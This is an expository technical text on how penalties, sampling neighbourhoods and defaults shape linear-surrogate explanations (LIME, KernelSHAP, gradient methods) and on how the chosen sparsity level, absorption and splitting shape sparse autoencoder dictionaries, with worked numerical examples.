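When two input features are copies of each other, infinitely many linear surrogates are equally faithful, and the fitting procedure has to pick one. A penalty makes this choice directly. The most popular methods for explaining neural networks with linear surrogates also generate their own samples for the fit, and how they generate them often affects the result far more than the penalty does.

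### Ridge, lasso and a change of units

In the running example, where the network computes $2x_2$ and the data always have $x_1 = x_2$, ridge regression adds the squared penalty $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the objective is

$$(2 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

and its minimum is at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+\lambda)$. That is 0.995 each for $\lambda = 0.01$, and it approaches (1, 1) as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Squaring makes one large weight more expensive than two small ones: (1, 1) costs 2 and the correct surrogate, (0, 2), costs 4. Ridge therefore gives half the credit to an input that the network ignores.

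The lasso instead penalizes absolute values, $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. Every split of the 2 into non-negative parts has the same penalty, $2\lambda$, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are tied, while (3, −1) is ruled out because its penalty is $4\lambda$. The solver determines which of the tied solutions is reported. Coordinate descent, a common solver, starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time. If it adjusts $w_1$ first, it raises that weight to $2 - \lambda/2$. Raising $w_2$ would then add more to the penalty than it removed from the error, so $w_2$ stays at zero and the surrogate is (2, 0), or very close to it. If it adjusts $w_2$ first, the result is (0, 2), so whether the explanation names the right input depends on the order of the columns in the table.

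A change of units also breaks the tie. Suppose the table records $x_1$ in units that make it 1.1 times as large. A perfect surrogate now needs $1.1w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Putting all the weight on $x_1$ takes $w_1 = 2/1.1$, which gives a penalty of 1.82, while putting it all on $x_2$ still gives a penalty of 2. The lasso solution is then (1.82, 0) whatever the column order, so the choice of units determines which input the explanation credits. Units that made $x_1$ a tenth smaller would have produced the correct answer, (0, 2), but again only because of the units.

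Ridge also depends on units, but more gradually. If $x_1$ is scaled up by a factor $c$, ridge assigns it a share $c^2/(1+c^2)$ of the output. This share is 55% for $c = 1.1$ and 99% for $c = 10$, the factor for converting centimetres to millimetres.

The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs so that they all have the same variance. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) warn in *bLIMEy* that without a step like this, the weights of a linear surrogate are not comparable and the explanation is uninformative. When inputs are exact copies of each other, though, standardising only restores the tie between them.

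It doesn't make the lasso safe in other cases either. Suppose a network adds two independent, standardised inputs, and the table has a third column, which the network ignores, that holds their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to give it the same variance. The correct weights, (1, 1, 0), have an L1 norm of 2. A weight of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on the third column alone reproduces the output exactly and has a smaller L1 norm, so the lasso explanation wrongly shows the network using only that column.

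### Near-copies and the elastic net

The elastic net charges for both absolute values and squares, with separate strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For exact copies the absolute part is the same for every non-negative split, so the squared part decides and the result is (1, 1). Inputs that are only highly correlated also tend to get similar weights. At the minimum, the slope of the objective is zero in each weight. Subtracting the conditions for two positive weights cancels the absolute charges and leaves

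$$\lambda_2\,(w_i - w_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - x_j)(f(x) - g(x))\big].$$

If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are copies, the right side is zero and the weights must be equal. For standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$, it follows that

$$|w_i - w_j| \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]},$$

so the weights draw together as $\rho$ approaches 1. Zou and Hastie, who introduced the elastic net in 2005, called this the grouping effect and proved a similar bound. They regarded it as an advantage, for instance when an analyst wants to find all the genes in a pathway and not one arbitrary member. For a surrogate it is an advantage only if the network uses the whole group.

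The table below gives the weights fitted under each penalty in the running example. In the first two columns, the penalty strength is close to zero. In the third, the inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and each penalty has a strength of 0.01.

| Penalty | Exact copies | $x_1$ recorded 1.1 times as large | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (ridge) | (1, 1) | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.5, 1.5) |
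| Absolute values (lasso) | any non-negative split | (1.82, 0) | (0, 2.0) |
| Both, in equal strength (elastic net) | (1, 1) | (1.02, 0.88) | (0.5, 1.5) |

When the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the correct surrogate is still the unique best fit, but a ridge penalty of 0.01 gives the unused input $x_1$ a third of the weight of the used one, while $R^2$ falls only from 1 to 0.999. The lasso gets this case right because the network depends on a single input. In the elastic net, for small penalties, the absolute part has to be about 400 times as strong as the squared part before $x_1$ drops out.

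### LIME step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes up inputs, records the network's outputs for them and fits a weighted sum that counts the inputs closest to the case in question most heavily. Sokol and colleagues treat it as one assembly of interchangeable parts, and an analyst who calls the software without arguments accepts a default for each part. For tabular data, the documentation of the LIME package gives these:

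| Step | Default | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bin | cut each numerical feature at its quartiles | which conditions an explanation can mention |
| Perturb | 5,000 samples | the inputs on which the surrogate is fitted |
| Query | for a classifier, the probability of class 1 | which output the surrogate imitates |
| Weight | exponential kernel of width $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features | how much distant samples count |
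| Select | "auto", at most 10 features | which features can appear |
| Fit | ridge regression | the size and sign of each weight |
| Display | sort by absolute weight | what the reader meets first |

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe how LIME perturbs the data. For each feature, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. Like TREPAN, it draws each feature separately, so the two copied columns in the running example no longer match. The penalty therefore doesn't have to choose between equally good fits, and $x_1$ correctly gets a weight of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives no weight to any feature the model doesn't use.

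The surrogate's inputs are yes/no variables, one per feature, which equal 1 when a sample falls into the same bin as the row under explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the weight that each variable gets when there are many samples and no penalty. Their formula amounts to a difference between two averages of the network's output:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in the row's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ outside it}\big]$$

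The subscript $\pi$ means that the averages use the kernel weights. A LIME weight is therefore the effect of being in this range compared with being outside it, whereas most readers expect a weight in a linear model to be a slope.

The running example shows how different it is. Let both columns range evenly from 0 to 4, and let the row be (1.7, 1.7). With four bins, 1.7 lies between 1 and 2, where the network's average output is 3. The averages in the other three bins are 1, 5 and 7, or 4.33 overall, so LIME gives $x_2$ a weight of −1.33. A reader would see a negative bar, even though raising $x_2$ always raises the output. With five bins, 1.7 falls in the middle one, where the average output is 4, the same as outside it. The weight is then zero, and the explanation shows the network using neither input.

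Garreau and von Luxburg found the same cancellation in an experiment with a ten-feature linear model and evenly spread training data. Going from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero, although the model and the row being explained had not changed. They call the effect undesirable. The package also returns the surrogate's $R^2$, which in the running example is below 0.1 with four bins and zero with five, so an analyst who checks it will know that the surrogate has captured almost nothing.

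### Which of LIME's defaults matter

The ridge penalty determined which surrogate was reported for copied columns, but at its default strength it has almost no effect in LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with no penalty, with the default $\lambda = 1$ and with $\lambda = 1000$. They describe the first two sets of results as indistinguishable, and only the third setting shrank the weights noticeably. The default penalty is weak because LIME adds it to the sum of squared errors over 5,000 samples, so its strength per sample is only 0.0002. That would still be enough to choose (1, 1) among tied surrogates, but separate sampling has already removed the ties. Another library, Xplique, sets its default ridge strength for LIME to 2, which probably also matters little as long as there are thousands of samples.

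Under "auto", the package chooses how to select features based on how many the analyst requests. For seven or more, it fits all features and keeps those with the largest weights. For six or fewer, it uses forward selection, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* describes the same rule for the R version. With numerical features, the two methods should agree except when sampling noise reorders near-ties, because the yes/no variables are independent and take the value 1 equally often, so the feature that improves the fit most also has the largest weight. Independence also means that dropping a feature hardly changes the weights of the rest.

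Kernel width is another matter. A sample that falls outside the row's bin on $k$ features gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the width. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is about 15% wider than the $0.75\sqrt{d}$ in the documentation.) At the documented default, a sample that shares no bin at all with the row still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that shares every bin, whatever the number of features. An explanation with "local" in its name thus averages over most of the range of the data.

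For a linear model the width makes no difference to the weights, as Garreau and von Luxburg prove. It matters when features interact. Take a network that outputs 1 when both of its inputs are in their top quarter or when neither is, and 0 otherwise. The row has both inputs in the top quarter. When $x_2$ is in its top quarter, having $x_1$ there as well raises the output by 1; when $x_2$ is not, it lowers the output by 1. If a share $q$ of the total kernel weight lies on samples with $x_2$ in its top quarter, the weight on $x_1$ is

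$$\beta_1 = q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1.$$

At the default width, $q$ is 34%, so LIME reports −0.32. At a width of 0.5, $q$ is 71%, so LIME reports +0.42. The sign changes even though the network, the row and the samples stay the same. If $x_1$ alone left its top quarter, the output for this row would fall from 1 to 0, so only the positive sign correctly describes the effect of that change.

The effect also occurs with real data. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a kernel regressor (a smooth non-linear model) to a wine dataset and plotted LIME's weights against the width. The weight of one of the first four features changed sign as the width varied. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, includes a warning that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

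Advice on choosing a kernel width conflicts. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, since the weights then stabilise. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, come close to the opposite view. They trained a random forest on three features, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, where the correct output is 1 only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ both exceed −1/3. When $v_2$ is below that threshold, $v_1$ makes no difference to the output. LIME at its usual width gave $v_1$ about the same importance on both sides of the threshold. They then tried five widths, from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points, and the narrower ones showed the dependence on $v_2$ more clearly. Bladen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the formula predicts the same result. Narrowing the kernel makes the explanation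 describe the row rather than the whole dataset, but also makes it less stable.

The penalty matters again when the kernel is very narrow. With ten features, the 5,000 samples have a combined weight of about 2,600 at the default width but only 0.14 at a width of 0.5. A ridge penalty of strength 1 has a negligible effect at the default width, but at 0.5 it dominates the fit and drives every coefficient towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg report that all coefficients vanish as the width goes to zero, but they present this as a property of the fit without a penalty. That can't be right in general, because their own formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. The vanishing coefficients in their plots, which they made with the default penalty, more likely come from the ridge term.

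### KernelSHAP's limit of ten features

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works for any model. It switches off many combinations of features by replacing their values with ones from the background data, then fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, weighting each combination. With the right weights, the regression's coefficients are the Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a total among players.

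SHAP's default for feature selection matters much more than LIME's ridge penalty. In the current documentation, the default for `l1_reg` is "num_features(10)", which keeps at most ten features. It uses a debiased lasso, in which the lasso chooses the features and a second fit without the penalty sets their values. Until version 0.47.0 the default was "auto", which selected features with AIC (a criterion that trades fit against the number of features) if the samples covered less than 20% of all possible combinations, and otherwise did no feature selection. The change had been planned for version 0.29, according to a warning reproduced in the documentation of Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit.

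A network with 12 features has 4,096 feature combinations, and the default of 2,072 samples covers about half of them. Under the old default, KernelSHAP would have kept all 12 features in the regression. Under the new one, at least two features get a value of exactly zero, which a reader may well take to mean that the network does not use them.

The remaining values change as well, because SHAP values must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If 20 features contribute equally to a prediction, each should get a twentieth of that difference. With ten at zero, the other ten must average a tenth, twice their true share. Which ten keep nonzero values would depend on sampling noise or on the order in which the lasso selects tied features. LIME's values don't have to add up to this difference, so its own limit of ten features shortens the list without inflating the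 remaining values.

### Eight methods as linear fits

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted sum to a network's outputs on altered inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that six other common methods can be written in the same way, including several that involve no visible fitting. Their general form is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

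Here $x_0$ is the input being explained, $\xi$ is random noise that alters it, and $Z$ is the distribution of that noise, which defines the neighbourhood. $G$ is the class of linear models. The loss $\ell$ is the squared difference between either the outputs of $f$ and $g$ or their gradients, the lists of slopes with respect to each input feature.

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, computes the network's gradient at each noisy input and reports the average. The gradient of a linear surrogate is its weight vector $w$, which is the same everywhere. The $w$ with the smallest mean squared distance from the network's gradients at the noisy inputs is their average, which is what SmoothGrad reports.

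The next table lists all eight. The last column shows the weight on $x_2$ at the row (1.7, 1.7) when each one is applied to the running example.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Weight on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | outputs | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | the same | gradients | 2 |
| Vanilla Gradients | the same, with the noise shrinking to zero | gradients | 2 |
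| Integrated Gradients | input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients | 3.4 |
| Gradient × Input | the same, with the number close to 1 | gradients | 3.4 |
| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential kernel | outputs | 3.4 |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley kernel | outputs | 3.4 |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | outputs | 3.4 |

For a linear network, Han and colleagues show that methods with added noise recover the network's weights, and that the others recover each weight multiplied by the input's value. All eight methods give $x_1$ a weight of zero. Their weights for $x_2$ differ because the methods with added noise measure the slope, which is 2, while the others measure how much the output would fall if $x_2$ were zero, which is 3.4.

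This framework simplifies LIME and KernelSHAP by setting features to zero where the packages draw or fill in values from data. On the same row, KernelSHAP gives −0.6 when the background data have an average of 2, because the row's output of 3.4 is 0.6 below the average output. LIME gives −1.33 with quartile bins and 0 with five bins instead of four. Correct computations can therefore give five different numbers for one input of one trivial network: 2, 3.4, −0.6, −1.33 and 0.

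The loss can matter less than the neighbourhood. C-LIME and SmoothGrad define the neighbourhood with the same noise but use different losses. Han and colleagues cite a proof by Agarwal and others that the two methods converge to the same explanation in expectation.

### The no-free-lunch result

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the network itself belongs to the class $G$. They measure how far the network is from that class by the largest error of the best surrogate in it, $d(f, G) = \min_g \max_x \ell$. They show that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$.

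The smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in $G$ can have over all inputs is $d(f, G)$. A surrogate's error therefore reaches at least $d(f, G)$ in any neighbourhood that includes its worst input. For example, suppose a network computes $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and error is measured as an absolute difference. The best straight line is the constant 0.5, which has a worst error of 0.5. The tangent at $x = 0.5$ is $x - 0.25$, which is within 0.01 of the network for any input within 0.1 of that point but is wrong by 2.25 at $x = -1$.

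This result is weak on its own because it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may be one nobody would care about. The experiments of Han and colleagues are more informative about ordinary use. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, and explained 100 of its predictions. They then disturbed the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Each group did best on the test that disturbed inputs in the way its own methods do, so the choice of test largely determines which methods rank highest.

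The theorem does not apply when the network is linear, because $d(f, G)$ is then zero. In the running example, the surrogate (0, 2) matches the network exactly in every neighbourhood.

### Same inputs or different inputs

In this framework, the penalty and the neighbourhood are separate parts of the objective. Han and colleagues sketch a "SparseSmoothGrad", which adds a penalty for each non-zero weight to SmoothGrad's loss and leaves the noise unchanged. Such a penalty affects which surrogate is selected but not the inputs on which fidelity is judged, and if it is small, it selects one member of the Rashomon set. Changing the neighbourhood changes those inputs, and so changes the Rashomon set. In the running example, ridge and lasso select different points on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, whereas a neighbourhood with $x_1 \ne x_2$ rules out every point on that line except (0, 2).

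Two disagreeing explanations from different neighbourhoods may therefore not be equally faithful surrogates. The network that outputs 1 for "both or neither" gave LIME weights of −0.32 and +0.42 at two kernel widths. When each surrogate is scored with its own kernel weights, the first has an $R^2$ of 0.18 and the second 0.30. When the kernels are swapped, the scores are −0.9 and −1.1, so each surrogate does worse than a constant would under the other's kernel weights. Each is the unique best linear fit in its own neighbourhood, and no penalty was involved in choosing between them. An analyst who finds two such explanations can score both on one stated set of inputs, and will often find that only one is faithful there.

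These scores also show why $R^2$ is a poor guide to the kernel width. The narrower kernel scored higher, but its score was computed on different inputs. Choosing the width with the highest score selects the neighbourhood where a weighted sum can most easily imitate the network, which may have nothing to do with what the analyst wanted to know. An analyst who wants to know what would happen to this row after a small change should use a neighbourhood of small changes, even if the fit is worse there.

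Bladen and colleagues note that researchers still have no widely accepted criterion for choosing the kernel width when the true structure is unknown, though many have tried to supply one. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) review 48 LIME-related techniques and sort them by the problem they address: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or efficiency. Several adjust the kernel. OptiLIME, for instance, searches for a width that balances the surrogate's fidelity against the stability of its weights. Others replace the random sampling or the weighted-sum surrogate.

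These variants are hard to compare. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them and no agreed standard for evaluating them. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. If a variant also changes the sampling, a higher fidelity score may be due as much to easier inputs as to a better surrogate.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, still list kernel width, distance measure and perturbation strategy among the sensitive settings that users must tune. Their variant replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree whose splits are smooth enough to train by gradient descent, and they measure its fidelity as $R^2$ on the perturbed samples. This comparison is fair between surrogates fitted to the same samples, where a more flexible surrogate should score higher, but it does not show whether those samples were the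 right ones to use.

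## How the required sparsity changes the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations inside a network, whereas the surrogates described so far approximate its outputs. Analysts read the SAE's dictionary as a list of concepts that the network represents. Before training, they have to choose how many entries the dictionary has and roughly how many may be active at once. Both choices change which concepts are on the list, and the SAE that reconstructs the activations best can have the wrong ones.

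### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in the code belongs to one dictionary entry, which researchers often call a latent to distinguish it from the features that the network itself represents. A latent fires when its number is above zero. It then adds a multiple of its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU) or applies a stricter cut-off. Training minimizes

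$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2\big] + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ charges for activity in the code. Three common designs keep the code sparse in different ways:

| Design | What keeps the code sparse | How the analyst sets L0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | a charge on the sum of the activations | indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
| TopK | a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations | directly, as $k$ |
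| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each latent, and a charge for each latent above its threshold | indirectly, through $\lambda$ |

Halving the activations and doubling the decoder columns halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that fixing every column's length at 1 prevents this. The penalty also favors smaller activations even when the same latents fire, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this drawback as the reason for a later design. TopK avoids the drawback but sets the same limit on active latents for simple and complicated inputs. The BatchTopK variant therefore limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch.

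### Why a good reconstruction doesn't determine the dictionary

Without a sparsity rule, an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly using almost any directions. For example, suppose the activations are two-dimensional and the SAE has four latents with directions $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the encoder uses the same directions, the first pair of latents contributes $(u\cdot x)\,u$ and the second pair contributes $(v\cdot x)\,v$, which add up to $x$. This holds however $u$ and $v$ are rotated together, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error.

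Sparsity can favor one dictionary over others that reconstruct the activations equally well. If every activation lies along one of two perpendicular axes, a dictionary aligned with those axes needs one latent per input, while any rotated dictionary needs two. But sparsity doesn't always determine a unique solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse codes can represent one activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, and that learning the dictionary increases the ambiguity. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that designs with the same L0 and reconstruction also differ in how closely their dictionaries agree between seeds.

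In the example, the right L0 was obvious from the data. For a language model, nobody knows how many features are active on a typical word, so the analyst has to guess the right L0.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what happens when the guessed sparsity is wrong. Their main result appears with just two features. Suppose a network represents the features as perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. An SAE with two latents and no biases can use only one latent per input. It picks the latent that fits best and projects the input onto that latent's direction. The true dictionary is $(f_1, f_2)$, and the mixed dictionary below replaces $f_1$ with $0.8f_1 + 0.6f_2$.

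| Active features | Share of inputs | Error, true dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ only | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| $f_2$ only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| both | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.088 |

The average number of active features is 1.2, so a limit of one is slightly too low. When both features are active, the true dictionary must leave one out, while the mixed latent captures most of both. The mixed dictionary has less than a quarter of the true dictionary's error, so training would select it. An analyst who reads it will misinterpret both features, because the first latent represents a blend of the two and the second fires only when $f_2$ occurs without $f_1$.

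Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens for any number of features whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE has slots. Tilting one latent slightly towards a feature that the SAE leaves out reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt, but increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the overall error. In one experiment with five features, they started training at the true dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary.

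The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. Its formula gives positive mixing for any two features that compete for a slot, including negatively correlated ones. In the experiments, positively correlated features mixed positively, negatively correlated ones mixed negatively, and uncorrelated ones didn't mix. This is probably because the SAE in the proof has no biases. A trained SAE can use its bias to subtract the average activation, and what remains depends on whether the features occur together more or less often than they would by chance.

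Negative mixing may be the more serious problem in practice, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

They also built a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. On such a plot, a method that found the true features would rank below one that blended them.

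### Too many active latents

A limit that is too high lets the tie back in. Suppose every input contains either $f_1$ or $f_2$, never both, and the SAE may use two latents. The directions $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2$ and $f_2 - \tfrac12 f_1$ then reconstruct everything perfectly, since

$$f_1 = \tfrac43\big(f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2\big) + \tfrac23\big(f_2 - \tfrac12 f_1\big)$$

and the same holds with the features swapped. Any fraction between 0 and 1 works as well as one half. Both latents fire on every input, and each contains a negative part of the other feature. A TopK rule has no reason to prefer the true dictionary here. An L1 charge does: with columns of length 1, it charges 2.24 for this code and 1 for the correct one.

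In the test with 50 features, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE found the right features, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Two SAEs with the same final settings can therefore have different dictionaries because L0 changed differently during training. With JumpReLU, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 near 11 without intervention, so the results depend much less on the analyst's guess with some penalties.

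### A proxy for the right L0

On a real network there are no true features to compare with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure how much the latents' directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns $d_i$ and $d_j$ in a dictionary of $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the test with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

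They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. As a separate check, they trained classifiers that could use only a few latents on more than 100 tasks, and these also did best when the SAE's L0 was near 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate that the right L0 is around 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE latents, have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

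The evidence that a very low L0 does damage is good, because two different measurements agree. The claim about most SAEs is weaker, because it rests on comparing SAEs for many networks with a target from one layer of one network, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect narrower SAEs to need a lower L0. The proxy also depends on the assumption that the network's own features hardly overlap. If a network stores "cat" and "dog" in similar directions, a correct dictionary would have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than the proxy favours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the proxy mainly for ruling out bad values of L0, since some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

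Earlier results on the same network point to a lower L0. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, on the first letters of words. The cleanest latents for this task came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The paper warned against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varied by letter. Perhaps no single value suits every latent, since in the later work an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents purer and others more mixed.

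### Absorption

Even a well-chosen L0 doesn't prevent feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the network's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" part. The network therefore still had the first-letter information for "short", even though the "starts with S" latent didn't fire.

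A sparsity penalty directly rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the general feature ("starts with S") and $f_2$ the specific one ("short"), so that $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on $f_1$ alone | Activation on $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
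| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

On an input with both features, the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The whole family is therefore equally faithful, and only the penalty ranks its members. If $p_{10}$ is the share of inputs with $f_1$ alone and $p_{11}$ the share with both, the L1 charge is

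$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11},$$

which is lowest at full absorption. With $f_1$ alone on 20% of inputs and both on 5%, the charge falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The derivation lets the specific latent's decoder column grow longer as $\delta$ rises, but decoder columns usually have a fixed length. If that length is 1, the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the sparsity penalty falls only to 0.27. Full absorption still gives the lowest penalty, but by a smaller margin. A TopK rule has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but at $\delta = 1$ the general latent doesn't fire, which frees a slot for another latent.

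In a simulation with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength, because one latent can't adjust two strengths separately. The general feature's own latent then fired as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1.

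To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize each first letter from the network's activations. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. A word counts as absorbed if none of the latents for its letter activate and one other latent, whose direction partly aligns with the classifier's, has by far the largest effect on the network's answer. The rate rose as the dictionary grew and as L0 fell, and they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. They consider the rate an underestimate because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together.

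The two-feature example that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for a low L0 is also a case of absorption. The feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. The true dictionary has an error of 0.40 and their mixed dictionary has an error of 0.154, but the directions $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, which are the decoder directions of full absorption, would have no error.

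### Splitting and larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary can also divide one feature among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Together the two latents cover the letter without the gaps that absorption leaves.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why sparsity favours larger, more specific dictionaries. In its example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents per input, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, both dictionaries reconstruct a blue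 square perfectly, but the L1 penalty is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Under a TopK rule with $k = 1$, the six-latent dictionary must omit either the colour or the shape.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same penalty strength. As the number of latents grew, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The larger SAEs were therefore more faithful, and some of the differences between the SAEs reflect information the smaller ones lack.

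To test whether the latents in a larger SAE capture new information or only divide a smaller SAE's latents more finely, they inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Latents that did have a counterpart tended to increase the error by duplicating its information, unless they replaced the counterpart.

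The second experiment tested whether latents can be divided. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

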